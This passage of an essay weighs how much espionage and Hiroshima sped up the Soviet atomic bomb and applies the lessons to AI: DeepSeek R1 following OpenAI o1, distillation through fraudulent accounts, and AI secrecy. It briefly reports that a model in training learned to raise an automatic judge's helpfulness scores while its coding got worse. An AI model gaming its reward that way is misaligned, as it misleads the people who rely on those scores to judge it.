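Sudoplatov's memoirs, published in 1994, made the largest claims and have the weakest support. FAS disputed the charges against Oppenheimer and Bohr and criticised how his co-authors had put the chapter together. They used anecdotes that Sudoplatov's son remembered other people telling over lunch and dinner, and polished the result until readers could no longer tell who was speaking.

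Khariton and Smirnov answered the intelligence veterans in a lecture at the Kurchatov Institute, the successor to Laboratory No. 2. They pointed to the work Soviet nuclear physicists had done before 1941. In the version the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists published in May 1993, they suggested that some members of the secret service had exaggerated the service's role. The Soviet Union, unlike the United States, had kept no historical record of its project, so the participants had to piece the story together from fragments.

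Khariton had read the intelligence and had already admitted that the first bomb was a copy, so he is a better witness than colleagues who had never known about the stolen documents, though he was also defending his life's work.

Much of the quarrel was about who had done the work rather than how long it would have taken without espionage. Even if Soviet physicists and engineers did nearly all of it themselves, the spies could still have saved them a year or more.

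Russian intelligence soon took a similar position. After reports about the record of Bohr's interview, its deputy head, Vyacheslav Trubnikov, acknowledged that Soviet scientists had used foreign information but insisted that they had done most of the work. He said that nobody could simply look at an atomic bomb and copy it. The Moscow Times' *Ex KGB* adds that officials also softened their denials about Western scientists, conceding that some information might have come from them but still saying that none had been an agent.

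The most persuasive concession came from Vladimir Barkovsky, who had handled technical intelligence in London during the war. In 1996 he told several hundred veterans of the project, meeting at Dubna, near Moscow, that intelligence had saved time but was useful only to scientists who could interpret it. At the end he said the meeting had disproved the theory that espionage played the most important role. *Trinity at Dubna*, by Reed and Kramish, describes the meeting. Reed had designed American bombs, and Kramish had been a physicist on the Manhattan Project.

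Barkovsky was speaking against the interest of his own service, which makes him easier to believe. Reed and Kramish noticed that he told them nothing they did not already know. They were more doubtful about the scientists. Speaker after speaker said they had worked without foreign intelligence, but Reed and Kramish asked, "But how would they know?", since Kurchatov had kept the stolen documents from most of his staff.

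Liya Sokhina, a chemist who joined the plutonium plant in 1948, said that American secrets and the Smyth Report had helped, but that Soviet workers still had to do the dangerous job of producing plutonium. Her account fits the evidence well. The chemists found that their process removed impurities more than a thousand times less effectively than the Radium Institute had predicted, and they had to redevelop it with ordinary university equipment and no protection from radiation. Barkovsky agreed that this kind of practical skill was virtually impossible to steal, even though Soviet intelligence had contacts at Hanford and Oak Ridge.

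### What later historians add

Holloway said in a 2018 interview with the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History that Soviet scientists could have gone ahead without the intelligence, "though I think more slowly", but he did not say how much more slowly. He also pointed out that the bomb was early only by American expectations. Kurchatov had first promised it for 1947, so it was well behind the Soviet schedule. That delay doesn't measure the value of the espionage either, because Kurchatov already had the spies' reports when he made the promise and was too optimistic.

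Gordin and Wellerstein both give reasons for a modest estimate of the years saved. Obtaining uranium and building the necessary industry slowed the project most, and the spies helped least with those tasks.

Haynes and Klehr put more weight on the spies. In The Moscow Times' *Historians Unmask Fourth Soviet Spy in US Manhattan Nuclear Project* (2019), they say that before Seborer was identified, historians had long linked the quick Soviet success to three spies. Mark Kramer of Harvard said the discovery showed how widespread the spying was. But Seborer did not necessarily save the Soviets more time, since he may only have confirmed what the others had already reported.

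Zhang (2023), a historian at Jilin University in China, examines the start of the project using the hundreds of documents that Russia has published since the 1990s. In 1942 Soviet military intelligence asked the Academy of Sciences whether a uranium weapon was realistic. The Academy replied that it knew nothing about foreign work and thought a military use during the war unlikely. Zhang concludes that the Soviet project would have begun much later without the officials who knew of the foreign projects through intelligence, and that stolen results then let its scientists skip much of the experimental work.

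Zhang also shows how early the spies pointed to plutonium. Soviet physicists had regarded uranium-238 as useless for a bomb until reports arrived in late 1942 and early 1943 that a reactor could turn it into plutonium, which could be used in one. This was an important discovery, but the Smyth Report published it in August 1945. The value of learning it early therefore depends on what Kurchatov's small laboratory did with the idea in those two and a half years, when it had almost no uranium.

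In the most recent estimate, published in 2025, Kovalchuk and colleagues wrote that intelligence had shortened the work by about a year, but they give no calculation. They work at the institute that Kurchatov founded and present the project as a model of cooperation between scientists and spies. An estimate of one year suits that picture because it gives both groups substantial credit.

The year saved by espionage partly overlaps with the year credited to graphite reactors, because the stolen reports helped Kurchatov choose graphite. The German uranium, also credited with a year, may have brought the bomb itself forward by only a few months. The three years therefore can't be added together to conclude that the bomb would otherwise have come in 1952.

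The many estimates of one to two years do little to confirm each other, because Dean gave no method, the Joint Committee relied on an analogy, and the Federation of American Scientists was repeating what others had said. Like the American forecasters' "five years", "a year or two" may have become standard among people who had different reasons for it.

### A schedule with invented numbers

A simple schedule gives a better idea of how much time the spies could have saved. Suppose the Soviet Union needed 48 months from August 1945 to produce its fissile material, with or without spies, and its designers needed 36 months with stolen information and 54 months without it. The 48 months match the real programme, but the design times are invented.

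The two jobs go on side by side, and nobody can test a bomb until both are finished. So

months to the test = the larger of (months for materials, months for design).

With the spies, the design takes 36 months and the plutonium takes 48, so the bomb is ready after 48 months. Without them, the design takes 54 months, so the bomb is ready after 54. The spies save the designers 18 months but bring the bomb forward by only 6, because with their help the design is finished 12 months before the plutonium.

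Intelligence helped with reactors too. Kurchatov had read stolen reports on graphite reactors by 1943, and according to Reed and Kramish, intelligence sources warned him about the poisoning that can stop a reactor. If the materials had taken 57 months instead of 48 without this help, the test would have come 9 months later. Slower design work would not have added to this delay, because the designers would still have finished 3 months before the plutonium was ready.

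A later start does more damage because it delays everything. Hiroshima would surely have alarmed Stalin even if he had never heard of the Manhattan Project. But without the wartime intelligence he might have had no laboratory to expand, and Kurchatov would have had to gather his physicists first. If that had taken six months, both jobs would have finished six months later.

| Invented case | Materials ready (month) | Design ready (month) | Test (month) | Delay |
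|---|---|---|---|---|
| With spies | 48 | 36 | 48 | none |
| No spies, slower design | 48 | 54 | 54 | 6 months |
| No spies, slower design and reactors | 57 | 54 | 57 | 9 months |
| No spies, slower design and reactors, later start | 63 | 60 | 63 | 15 months |

The schedule also shows how much the spies' value depended on Hiroshima. If the Americans had kept their success secret and Stalin had ordered the crash programme a year later, the materials would have been ready in month 60. Kurchatov could have kept a few theorists and experimenters working on the design in the meantime, since they cost little. Even without stolen information, they would have finished by month 54, so the stolen design would have saved no time.

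In the real programme the designers had at most seven months to spare, so an extra 18 months of design work would have delayed the bomb by 11 to 18 months.

Without the warning about plutonium, the designers could plausibly have needed another 18 months. They might have worked on the simpler kind of bomb until they could study their own plutonium, and a Moscow laboratory produced the first few micrograms in December 1947. If they had switched to implosion early in 1948 and then needed three years, about as long as KB-11 spent on its own improved design, they would have tested a bomb early in 1951, close to what Szilard, Bethe and Seitz expected. The delay might also have been shorter, because Flerov, who had helped to discover spontaneous fission, worked for Kurchatov and could have suspected the problem much sooner.

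A reasonable estimate is therefore that espionage saved about a year, though anything from six months to two years is believable. A saving of three years or more would be hard to explain. Without the intelligence, either the designers would have had to lose more than three years, or the reactor builders would have had to go badly wrong even though they knew from the Smyth Report which kind of reactor had worked.

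### Britain, France and China

Three more countries built a bomb in the next fifteen years, and all of them had seen Hiroshima.

| State | Decision to build a bomb | First test | Months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet Union | August 1945 | August 1949 | 48 |
| Britain | January 1947 | October 1952 | 69 |
| France | December 1954 (approximate) | February 1960 | 62 |
| China | January 1955 | October 1964 | 117 |

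Britain is the most useful comparison because it knew more about the American bomb than any spy could have told Moscow. British scientists had helped design it at Los Alamos and could bring home experience as well as documents. Fuchs himself returned in 1946 and, as the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy notes, became head of theoretical physics at Harwell, Britain's main atomic research laboratory. Britain also shared in the uranium that Groves had bought. Yet Britain took 21 months longer than the Soviet Union. The gap is wider if the count begins in December 1945, when the British government approved a reactor to make plutonium but had not yet formally decided to build a bomb.

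The delay was mainly in production. Britain's first large plutonium reactor, at Windscale on the north-west coast of England, started only in October 1950, more than two years after the Soviet one. The United States had ended most atomic cooperation in 1946, so the British had to build their plants largely alone. They were short of money, steel and engineers, and the government also had houses to build and debts to pay. It could not use prisoners to build the plants, as the Soviet Union did. It also lacked Stalin's reason to hurry, since the only country with the bomb was an ally.

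If a British design from scratch takes 54 months in the invented schedule and the materials take 69, experience at Los Alamos does not bring the first test forward at all, because the design would be ready before the materials anyway. The real figures are unknown, but information about the weapon is worth most to a country that can produce its fissile material quickly. Stalin's mines and reactors therefore made Fuchs's reports more valuable than they would have been to a government in less of a hurry.

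The British case is evidence against the idea that the design was the main obstacle. If it had been, the British should have finished before the Soviet Union. But the two countries differed in too many other ways for us to use the British case to estimate how long the Soviet Union would have taken without spies.

France and China are harder to compare. French scientists had worked on the wartime project in Canada, but for almost a decade after the war French governments pursued research and reactors without committing to a bomb. The date in the table is approximate because the commitment came in stages. Once committed, France moved at about the British pace, with a much stronger economy than in 1945.

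China was much poorer, and it had more open help than any of the others. The Soviet Union trained Chinese scientists and supplied equipment for a uranium enrichment plant, then withdrew its experts in 1960. China still needed almost ten years. Soviet help must have saved it a good deal of time, but its sudden end also caused delay, and nobody can say exactly how large either effect was.

All four states saw the bomb demonstrated in August 1945, but their own first tests were spread over 15 years. Knowing that a bomb was possible evidently had little effect on when a state tested one until its government decided to fund the work.

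### Why Hiroshima has no figure

Steury faults the CIA's analysts for ignoring several Soviet advantages, including espionage and German scientists. The only one he calls "incalculable" is the certainty that a bomb could be made to work. The word is apt, because nobody seems to have produced an estimate of the time saved by the demonstration comparable to the year or two credited to espionage.

Part of the reason is that spies help with particular tasks. A historian can estimate from Soviet physicists' other work how long they would have taken to notice the problem with plutonium. Hiroshima mainly influenced Stalin, so estimating its effect in months means guessing when a secretive dictator would have made up his mind if the Americans had not used the bomb.

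There is also no good case to compare with the Soviet one. Every country that has built a bomb since 1945 knew it could be done, so none of them shows how long a follower takes without a demonstration. Before 1945, the United States went ahead with building a bomb and Germany did not, but both were fighting a world war. In the Soviet case, the Smyth Report and the end of the war helped at the same time.

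People also had less reason to estimate how many years Hiroshima's effect on Stalin saved, since nobody would be credited or imprisoned for it. Estimates for espionage mattered to American officials, who could prosecute spies and tighten security and needed to know how much harm had been done. They also mattered to Russian scientists and intelligence officers, who were competing for credit.

Stalin's later delay over the hydrogen bomb suggests the closest thing to an estimate of the demonstration's effect. If Washington had hidden its success, his order for the atomic bomb might have come a few months to about two years later, and the test might have been delayed by somewhat less. On those figures, the demonstration could have mattered less than espionage or twice as much.

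Even that range depends on the Soviets knowing that an atomic bomb could work, which the Americans could not have kept secret after destroying a city. If the Americans had never built a bomb, the Soviet Union might have taken ten years longer, or might not have tried until someone else did.

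## AI developers that followed a demonstrated capability, 2024 to 2026

More recent followers include AI developers, some of which have published what they built on and how much computing they used. The clearest case is reasoning models, which are language models trained to work through a problem at length before answering. OpenAI, the American company behind ChatGPT, announced its reasoning model o1 on 12 September 2024. The Chinese company DeepSeek published R1, a model with similar scores, in January 2025, about four months later.

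### What OpenAI revealed and what it hid

Researchers had known since 2022 that a language model often solves harder problems if it first writes out intermediate steps, known as a chain of thought. OpenAI trained o1 to do this much better through reinforcement learning. In this method, a model tries many answers and the training makes the rewarded ones more likely.

OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) reported that o1 solved 74% of the problems on the 2024 AIME, a difficult American mathematics exam for high-school students, with one attempt at each. The company's earlier model GPT-4o had solved 12%. Two charts showed the score rising steadily as OpenAI used more computing for reinforcement learning and as it gave the model more time to think. A rival could learn from this that the jump was possible, that reinforcement learning had produced it, and that more computing would probably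 bring more. Besides demonstrating the capability, the announcement described some of the method, as the Smyth Report had for the atomic bomb, but much more briefly.

OpenAI did not publish the algorithm or the training problems. It also hid the raw chains of thought and showed users only a summary, partly to protect its "competitive advantage". A rival could have trained its own model on the raw chains. But rumours about the project had already circulated under the codename "strawberry", as Willison (2024) recalled in *Notes on OpenAI’s new o1 chain-of-thought models*.

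### What DeepSeek already had

According to *DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), DeepSeek built R1 from its general-purpose model, DeepSeek-V3-Base, which had learned from 14.8 trillion tokens, or small pieces of text. That text ran up to July 2024, two months before OpenAI announced o1. DeepSeek trained R1 with its own reinforcement learning algorithm, GRPO, which it had published earlier in 2024. So when o1 appeared, DeepSeek already had the algorithm and had probably begun work on the base model.

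GRPO works by comparing a model's answers with one another. For each question, the model wrote 16 answers, and for mathematics a program gave each one a reward of 1 if the final result was correct and 0 if it was not. (A second reward, for correct formatting, is left out here.) The algorithm then gave every answer a score:

advantage = (reward − average reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards.

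If 4 of the 16 answers are correct, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43. Each correct answer gets an advantage of about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6, so the training makes correct answers more likely and wrong ones less likely. If all 16 are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that question. The method therefore works only on a model that can already solve some of the problems. Guo and colleagues note that V3-Base's training data included a great deal of mathematics and code, which let the model produce plausible answers for the training to select from.

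The first version, R1-Zero, learned to reason through reinforcement learning alone. Its AIME score rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, but its answers were hard to read and sometimes mixed English and Chinese. For the final R1, the team added several more stages, including training on thousands of worked examples in a more natural style, and the model scored 79.8%.

This took surprisingly little computing. The team used 512 Nvidia H800 chips for about 198 hours to train R1-Zero and another 80 hours to train R1, less than 12 days in all. With data preparation, the total was 147,000 chip-hours, or $294,000 at a rental price of $2 an hour. But that figure covers only the last step and leaves out what the company had already spent on V3-Base, salaries and trial runs on a smaller model.

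### How much did o1 help?

DeepSeek took four months to follow the announcement of o1. The announcement may have saved more or less time than that, depending on what DeepSeek would have done without it. The company already had the algorithm, the base model and the chips. It could still have lacked confidence that large-scale reinforcement learning was worth the effort, and o1 provided that confidence.

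DeepSeek also had evidence of its own. The team first tried the method on a model with 30 billion parameters (adjustable numbers), about a twentieth of the size of R1, and Guo and colleagues write that the promising results gave them the confidence to scale up. These trials were a small demonstration for the project's own staff, much as the F-1 reactor had been for Kurchatov's. o1 may have saved DeepSeek many months if it prompted the trials, but very little time if they began before September 2024.

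Alibaba's Qwen team also released a preview of a reasoning model before the end of 2024, and DeepSeek used it for comparison. That two developers followed within a few months suggests that any developer with a strong base model could have reproduced the method. But both had seen o1, so their speed doesn't show how quickly anyone would have developed the method without it.

DeepSeek then disclosed far more than OpenAI had. OpenAI had hidden o1's chains of thought to protect its lead, but four months later anyone could download R1, a model that produced its own chains of thought. DeepSeek released R1's weights, the learned numbers that make up the model, under a licence that lets almost anyone use them. It also published its training settings and some of its failures. In one experiment, the model learned to get higher scores from an automatic judge of helpfulness while its programming got worse.

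### How distillation works

Many people in Washington explain R1 differently. Mahmood (2026) told the House committee on China that DeepSeek had created it through a distillation attack. Distillation means training one AI model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher.

The technique has ordinary uses. Helen Toner, a policy researcher who sat on OpenAI's board from 2021 to 2023, explained in *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary* (2026) that the big AI companies routinely distil their own best models into smaller, cheaper ones. A follower that wants to distil a rival's model goes through four steps:

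1. It gets access to the teacher, usually by paying for it like any other customer.
2. It sends the teacher a large number of prompts about the skill it wants, such as writing code.
3. It collects the answers and discards the bad ones, for example code that fails its tests.
4. It trains the student to predict the teacher's answers piece by piece, which makes the student more likely to answer new questions in a similar way.

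The follower can also have the teacher grade the student's answers and use the grades as rewards in reinforcement learning. The follower does not obtain the teacher's weights by either method, and it still needs its own base model and chips. Toner stresses that distillation can speed up or replace only some stages of training.

DeepSeek distilled its own model. It collected about 800,000 samples, some 600,000 of them involving reasoning, and used them to train six smaller models from Alibaba's Qwen and Meta's Llama families. The distilled models reasoned better than the standard versions.

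It is much less clear that R1 itself came from distillation. Mahmood cites DeepSeek's paper as describing how the company used external data to improve R1. But in that paper, Guo and colleagues report that some of the web pages used to train V3-Base contained many answers written by OpenAI's models, so the base model may have learned from those models indirectly. They deny deliberately adding such text during the last phase of that training. The web pages could not have contained o1's reasoning, because the text predates o1's release and OpenAI never showed the raw chains of thought.

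That is DeepSeek's account, and the company had a reason to play down any copying. In February 2026 OpenAI told the same House committee that DeepSeek employees had found ways around its access restrictions and systematically harvested its models' outputs, according to Just Security. Both accounts could be true. The method DeepSeek's researchers describe can explain R1's reasoning without a teacher model, but that doesn't rule out the possibility that someone at the company also used one.

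### The accusations of 2026

The most detailed accusations come from Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (23 February 2026), it accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China, and it alleges that the three developers went through resellers. It says one reseller ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed the distillation traffic with ordinary requests.

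In June, Anthropic accused Alibaba in a letter to American lawmakers, according to Lawfare. Anthropic made a larger accusation in September, according to the radio station 93.5 The Lloyd.

| Developer | Exchanges with Claude, according to Anthropic | When |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | more than 150,000 | reported February 2026 |
| Moonshot | more than 3.4 million | reported February 2026 |
| MiniMax | more than 13 million | reported February 2026 |
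| Alibaba | 28.8 million | 22 April to 5 June 2026 |
| Alibaba | more than 151 million | May to July 2026 |

The two figures for Alibaba cover overlapping periods, so they can't be added together. The first averages about 640,000 exchanges a day and the second more than 1.6 million. Alibaba may have stepped up its campaign over the summer, or Anthropic may have become better at finding it.

DeepSeek, the best known of these companies, accounts for less than 1% of the exchanges reported in February. Its 150,000 exchanges are also far fewer than the 800,000 samples it used to train its own small models, while MiniMax's 13 million exchanges are many times that number. The comparison is rough, because one exchange need not yield one useful sample. DeepSeek also seems to have chosen its prompts carefully. In some, it asked Claude to imagine the reasoning behind a finished answer and write it out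 step by step, a way to reconstruct a chain of thought that DeepSeek could not see.

Anthropic's evidence that these developers were behind the accounts is fairly specific. The company says it traced DeepSeek's accounts to particular researchers and matched data from Moonshot's requests to the public profiles of senior staff. It detected MiniMax's campaign while it was still running and compared the timing with MiniMax's published plans. Other companies saw some of the same actors on their own systems. But Anthropic did not publish the underlying records, and it competes with the companies it accused.

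In April Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, singled out China in a memo about foreign distillation campaigns, according to ASIS, an association of security professionals. In July the US government accused Moonshot of copying an Anthropic model to develop its Kimi K3, and of using banned Nvidia chips, according to the OECD's *US Accuses China's Moonshot AI of Stealing Anthropic Model* (2026). On 8 September several agencies, including the National Security Agency, made accusations against six Chinese companies, including that Moonshot had trained Kimi K3 on data from Claude Fable 5 and the earlier Kimi K2 on data from OpenAI's GPT-4o, according to Caixin Global's *AI distillation in China leaves US tech giants at odds* (2026).

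OpenAI was slower to accuse Moonshot. When the government made its charge in July, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, called Kimi K3 "pretty good" and said it was too early to tell whether Moonshot had trained it on OpenAI's outputs (The Next Web, *OpenAI’s Brockman Says Kimi K3 Is ‘Pretty Good,’ Won’t Confirm Distillation*). On 30 September, OpenAI accused Moonshot of distilling OpenAI's models on a wide scale (Ruberry, 2026, *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models*).

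The accused companies have said little. None of the three named in February had responded when TechInformed published *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of Claude distillation*. In June Alibaba did not respond even to the Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper. In *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance*, Chen and Zhang (2026) quoted Tian Feng, former head of a research institute at the Chinese AI company SenseTime, who called the accusations an attempt to "kick away the ladder".

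China's commerce ministry replied to the September advisory the next day. A spokesperson called the charges groundless and described distillation as a neutral technique that developers everywhere use, including American ones (Chen and Li, 2026, *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*). That description of distillation is accurate, but it doesn't answer the charge that Chinese developers used fraudulent accounts and broke the American companies' terms of service.

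### What distillation is worth to a follower

The number of exchanges shows how hard a follower tried but is weak evidence of how much it gained. Anthropic claims that these Chinese developers' rapid progress depends "in significant part" on what they extracted from American models. Toner thinks distillation gives them some benefit but is unlikely to be the only or even the main reason they keep up, and she credits Chinese researchers with real innovation. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) notes that the disclosures do not measure the role of distillation in China's AI industry as a whole.

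Toner's position is easier to defend on the public evidence. Anthropic can see what a follower asked Claude, but not how the follower's model would have turned out without the answers. Anthropic also supports restrictions on selling chips to China, and argued in the same post that distillation makes those restrictions look less effective than they are.

ByteDance, the Chinese company that owns TikTok, might provide a comparison. In 2023 its founder, Zhang Yiming, reportedly barred researchers from distilling rivals' models and accepted that progress would be slower (Stan, 2026, *ByteDance banned AI distillation in 2023, before it was useful*). But ByteDance is much richer than a start-up such as Moonshot, so comparing their models would not isolate the effect of distillation.

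Distillation also makes a follower wait for the leader's next model before it can copy anything new, though the follower can catch up quickly on skills the leader is already selling. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax switched nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours. Reinforcement learning of the kind DeepSeek described doesn't require this wait, because the rewards come from checking answers and not from a teacher model.

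### Thefts from AI companies

Some people have simply stolen secrets. Toner describes three cases:

- In 2023 an attacker got into OpenAI's internal communication channels and took information about how the company develops its technology.
- In 2022 and 2023 Linwei Ding, a Chinese national working at Google, took large volumes of confidential files, many of them about Google's TPU chips, which it designs for AI. In January 2026 a conviction made Ding the first person found guilty of AI-related charges under the US Economic Espionage Act.
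- In April 2026 hackers took four terabytes of data from Mercor, a company that supplies training data to leading American developers.

Toner does not identify any model or chip that someone built with the stolen material. There is reason to doubt that the files in Ding's case helped much, because a chip design is of little use without a factory that can make the chip, and the Taiwanese company TSMC operates most of the factories that can make the most advanced chips. The Mercor data looks more immediately useful, since much of it could probably be used to train an advanced model.

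The OpenAI case is the hardest to assess. Toner notes that a valuable secret about training can fit in one sentence, and that researchers often take such secrets to new employers. A follower that heard one could use it without leaving a trace, and its own staff might not know where the idea came from.

None of the three thefts involved a leading model's weights, which Toner considers the most important thing for an AI company to protect. Anyone with the weights could run the model at once, without the months of research and the tens or hundreds of millions of dollars that went into training it. The file is probably several terabytes, so stealing it would be difficult but possible.

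### How far behind are the Chinese models?

One way to measure a follower's lag is to count the months until the follower matches a score the leader has published. For o1 and R1, the lag depends on the test.

| Test | o1-preview, September 2024 | o1, September 2024 | o1, December 2024 | R1, January 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (mathematics) | 44.6% | 74.4% | 79.2% | 79.8% |
| GPQA Diamond (advanced science) | 73.3% | 77.3% | 75.7% | 71.5% |
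| SimpleQA (short factual questions) | no figure | no figure | 47.0% | 30.1% |

DeepSeek passed OpenAI's September mathematics score in about four months. The lag was longer on the science questions, where R1 still scored slightly below o1-preview, the early version OpenAI had released in September. R1 was far behind on factual questions. DeepSeek had caught up fastest on problems whose answers a program can check, which is where its kind of reinforcement learning works best.

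These figures have several weaknesses. Each company tested its own model, and DeepSeek took o1's December scores from OpenAI's reports because o1 was hard to use from mainland China. Some test questions may have leaked into the training data. Guo and colleagues removed about six million texts from their mathematics data for this reason, but admit that their method would miss reworded questions. Release dates are also a poor guide to when a developer first had a capability, because a leading developer may hold back a better model for months.

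Later comparisons are less exact. In February 2026 DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax all had models in the top 15 of a leaderboard run by the testing company Artificial Analysis, according to TechInformed. Those ranks don't show how many months behind the models were, because the top 15 may be close together in ability or far apart. By the end of September Anthropic was warning that GLM-5.3, from the Chinese developer Z.ai, rivalled its own Claude Mythos at hacking, as Ruberry reported, but that is only one skill. Still, both comparisons fit a lag of months better than a lag of years.

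### What is it worth to know the method?

An experiment on AI models could test more directly what a follower gains from knowing how something was done. In an invented example, researchers have found a training method that raises a score by 20 points, and an experimenter asks two AI models to devise one as good. An older model that has never seen the method devises one that raises the score by 2 points, or 10% of the original gain. A newer model that has read about the method devises one that raises it by 12 points, or 60%.

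Knowing the method might explain the difference, but the newer model might also be better at research. To separate the two explanations, the experimenter would have to give the same model the same task twice, once with a description of the method and once without.

Even that would not isolate the demonstration effect, because a description would explain how the method works, which is more than o1's users knew about OpenAI's training. A closer imitation of September 2024 would tell a model only that a better method exists and how much better it is. A third version could add the method's name, and a fourth could give the full recipe.

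There is some reason to expect even the first of these hints to help. According to Normal Tech's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, AI agents now make progress on research tasks where success is easy to verify, but in much of research it is not. A published score gives a follower a target to check its work against, so it knows when to keep looking.

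## What the Soviet case implies for AI secrecy and chip controls

In *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb*, the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord (2022) studied the bomb as a guide to AI and thought the success of Soviet spying might be a particularly important lesson. He estimated that even with the security of wartime Los Alamos, key ideas would leak between two months and two years after a breakthrough. Ord therefore argued that safety research had to go on alongside AI development. Some people had suggested that a leading developer could race ahead and then use its lead to make the technology safe, but he thought leaks would leave it almost no lead.

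Ord's figures measure how fast ideas leaked, not how fast the Soviet Union caught up. The Soviets had a description of implosion by early 1945 but needed more than four years to test a bomb. Ord's conclusion fits AI better than the bomb, because a developer that already has chips and a good base model can try a new idea in weeks.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, drew a more alarming lesson in his long June 2024 essay *Situational Awareness*. He expected American companies to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI about as capable as people across most intellectual work, within a few years. In the chapter on security, *Lock Down the Labs*, he argued that they had to protect both their model weights and their "algorithmic secrets", the methods behind each advance. He thought protecting the methods was more urgent, and predicted that the companies would leak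 the key breakthroughs to the Chinese government within 12 to 24 months.

*America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) goes further, claiming that China has almost certainly penetrated all the leading American AI developers. It notes that a commission advising Congress on China has formally recommended a "Manhattan Project for AGI".

Critics doubt that the bomb is a good guide to AI. An article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2024) argues that the differences matter more than the similarities, because tens of companies and countries are developing AI. A RAND report compared AI with nuclear technology, the internet, encryption and genetic engineering, and found that none was a perfect match. It also argues that physical and non-physical things are hard to govern in the same way. Inspectors can weigh uranium to check whether any is missing, but this kind of check doesn't work for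 a copied file because the original is still there. Ord himself raised some of these objections, warning that AI is not a weapon, that the world is not on the brink of total war, and that companies may take the place of national programmes.

Aschenbrenner's main historical example is also weaker than he suggests. In 1940 the physicist Leo Szilard persuaded Enrico Fermi not to publish measurements showing that graphite would work in a reactor. The German physicist Walther Bothe then measured graphite wrongly, and the German project chose heavy water instead. Aschenbrenner concludes that Fermi's silence kept the Germans from finding their mistake and doomed their bomb. But according to Ord, Soviet physicists had published the correct result in an American journal in 1940, and the countries that needed it seem not to have noticed. The Germans also arranged the uranium in their reactors inefficiently,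 and their government never paid for an industrial programme. A paper by Fermi would have attracted more attention than the Soviet one, so his silence may have hindered the Germans, but it can hardly have been the deciding reason they didn't build a bomb.

### Has any AI release had the effect of Hiroshima?

Ord compares the decision to build a bomb to an auction in which every bidder pays and only a high enough bid wins anything. A government that spends too little, or backs something impossible, loses all its money. If p is the chance of success, V the value of having the weapon and C the cost, the project is worth starting when

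p × V > C.

Suppose a bomb would be worth 20 billion dollars to a government and cost 2 billion. The government should start if it puts the chance of success above 10%. Spies might raise its estimate from 5% to 8%, which would not change the decision, while an explosion raises it to nearly 100%. A rival's weapon can also raise the value of having a bomb, because being without one becomes more dangerous. That would explain why Stalin approved the hydrogen bomb in 1950, before anyone had shown that it could work.

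The nearest AI parallel is probably AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go. It beat the South Korean champion Lee Sedol in March 2016 and China's Ke Jie, the world's top player, in May 2017. In July 2017 the Chinese government published a plan to lead the world in AI by 2030. The investor Kai-Fu Lee later called AlphaGo China's "Sputnik moment", after the Soviet satellite that alarmed Americans in 1957.

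The match against Ke Jie cannot have been the main cause of the plan, despite the suggestive dates, because a government rarely writes a plan of that size in two months. The earlier match could have been. Unlike Stalin's decree, the plan set goals for ministries, local governments and companies, and gave no single body first claim on the country's resources.

When OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, Chinese companies responded faster than the Chinese state. Baidu presented a competing chatbot within four months. DeepSeek's parent company, a hedge fund, had bought thousands of Nvidia chips before ChatGPT existed. An unfinished bomb was worth nothing to Stalin, but companies like these can expect to earn money from AI well before any final breakthrough, and each small success funds the next attempt. They therefore do not need a demonstration like Hiroshima to get started.

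In June 2024 even Aschenbrenner thought that the Chinese leadership had probably not yet grasped the importance of AGI. If he was right, no release up to then had convinced Beijing of AGI's importance as Hiroshima convinced Moscow of the bomb's. The two and a half years since are harder to judge, because a crash programme might well be secret, and American analysts misjudged the Soviet one for four years. A Chinese release can also spur the United States. After DeepSeek released R1, the American investor Marc Andreessen called it "AI's Sputnik moment", and the release became a standard argument in Washington for moving faster.

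A government can alarm a rival by announcing a weapons project before it has anything to demonstrate. In October 1949 Oppenheimer and most of his fellow advisers to the US Atomic Energy Commission opposed building a hydrogen bomb, writing that mankind would be better off without a demonstration that one was feasible. Another adviser, the physicist Isidor Rabi, never forgave Truman for announcing the project when nobody knew how to make the weapon. Within a month of the announcement, Stalin signed decrees to develop a Soviet hydrogen bomb.

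*Against Aschenbrenner*, a reply to the essay, similarly argues that describing AI as a contest for national survival makes one more likely. Truman's announcement is a fairly good precedent. A public call for an American Manhattan Project could persuade Chinese leaders that they need one too, although nobody has shown that this has happened.

### Who can use a stolen secret

Ord gives an example of how a capable follower may need to learn little more than that a problem can be solved. In 1940 Soviet physicists thought a graphite reactor would need enriched uranium, because they had considered only an even mixture of uranium and graphite. In 1943 spies reported that the Americans and British were working on reactors that used natural uranium. The Soviet physicists then tried uneven arrangements and almost immediately found the right one, with lumps of uranium spaced regularly through the graphite.

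Secrets of this kind help only someone who can work out the rest. The Soviet Union had physicists who could do that in 1943, but it lacked the uranium to build the reactor for another three years. Leading Chinese AI developers have strong researchers and at least some of the computing they need, so a hint could help them more than it helped Kurchatov. But strong researchers are also more likely to find the answer without a hint.

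In 2024, Aschenbrenner expected the next breakthrough to come from reinforcement learning and similar methods, and thought China would be stuck without it once developers ran short of training text. OpenAI announced o1, a reasoning model, three months after his essay, and DeepSeek published its own, R1, four months after that. The breakthrough reached China well within his 12 to 24 months. But DeepSeek's researchers describe a method they largely developed themselves, and no public evidence shows that they stole OpenAI's. If their account is right, better security at OpenAI would not have kept reasoning models out of China.

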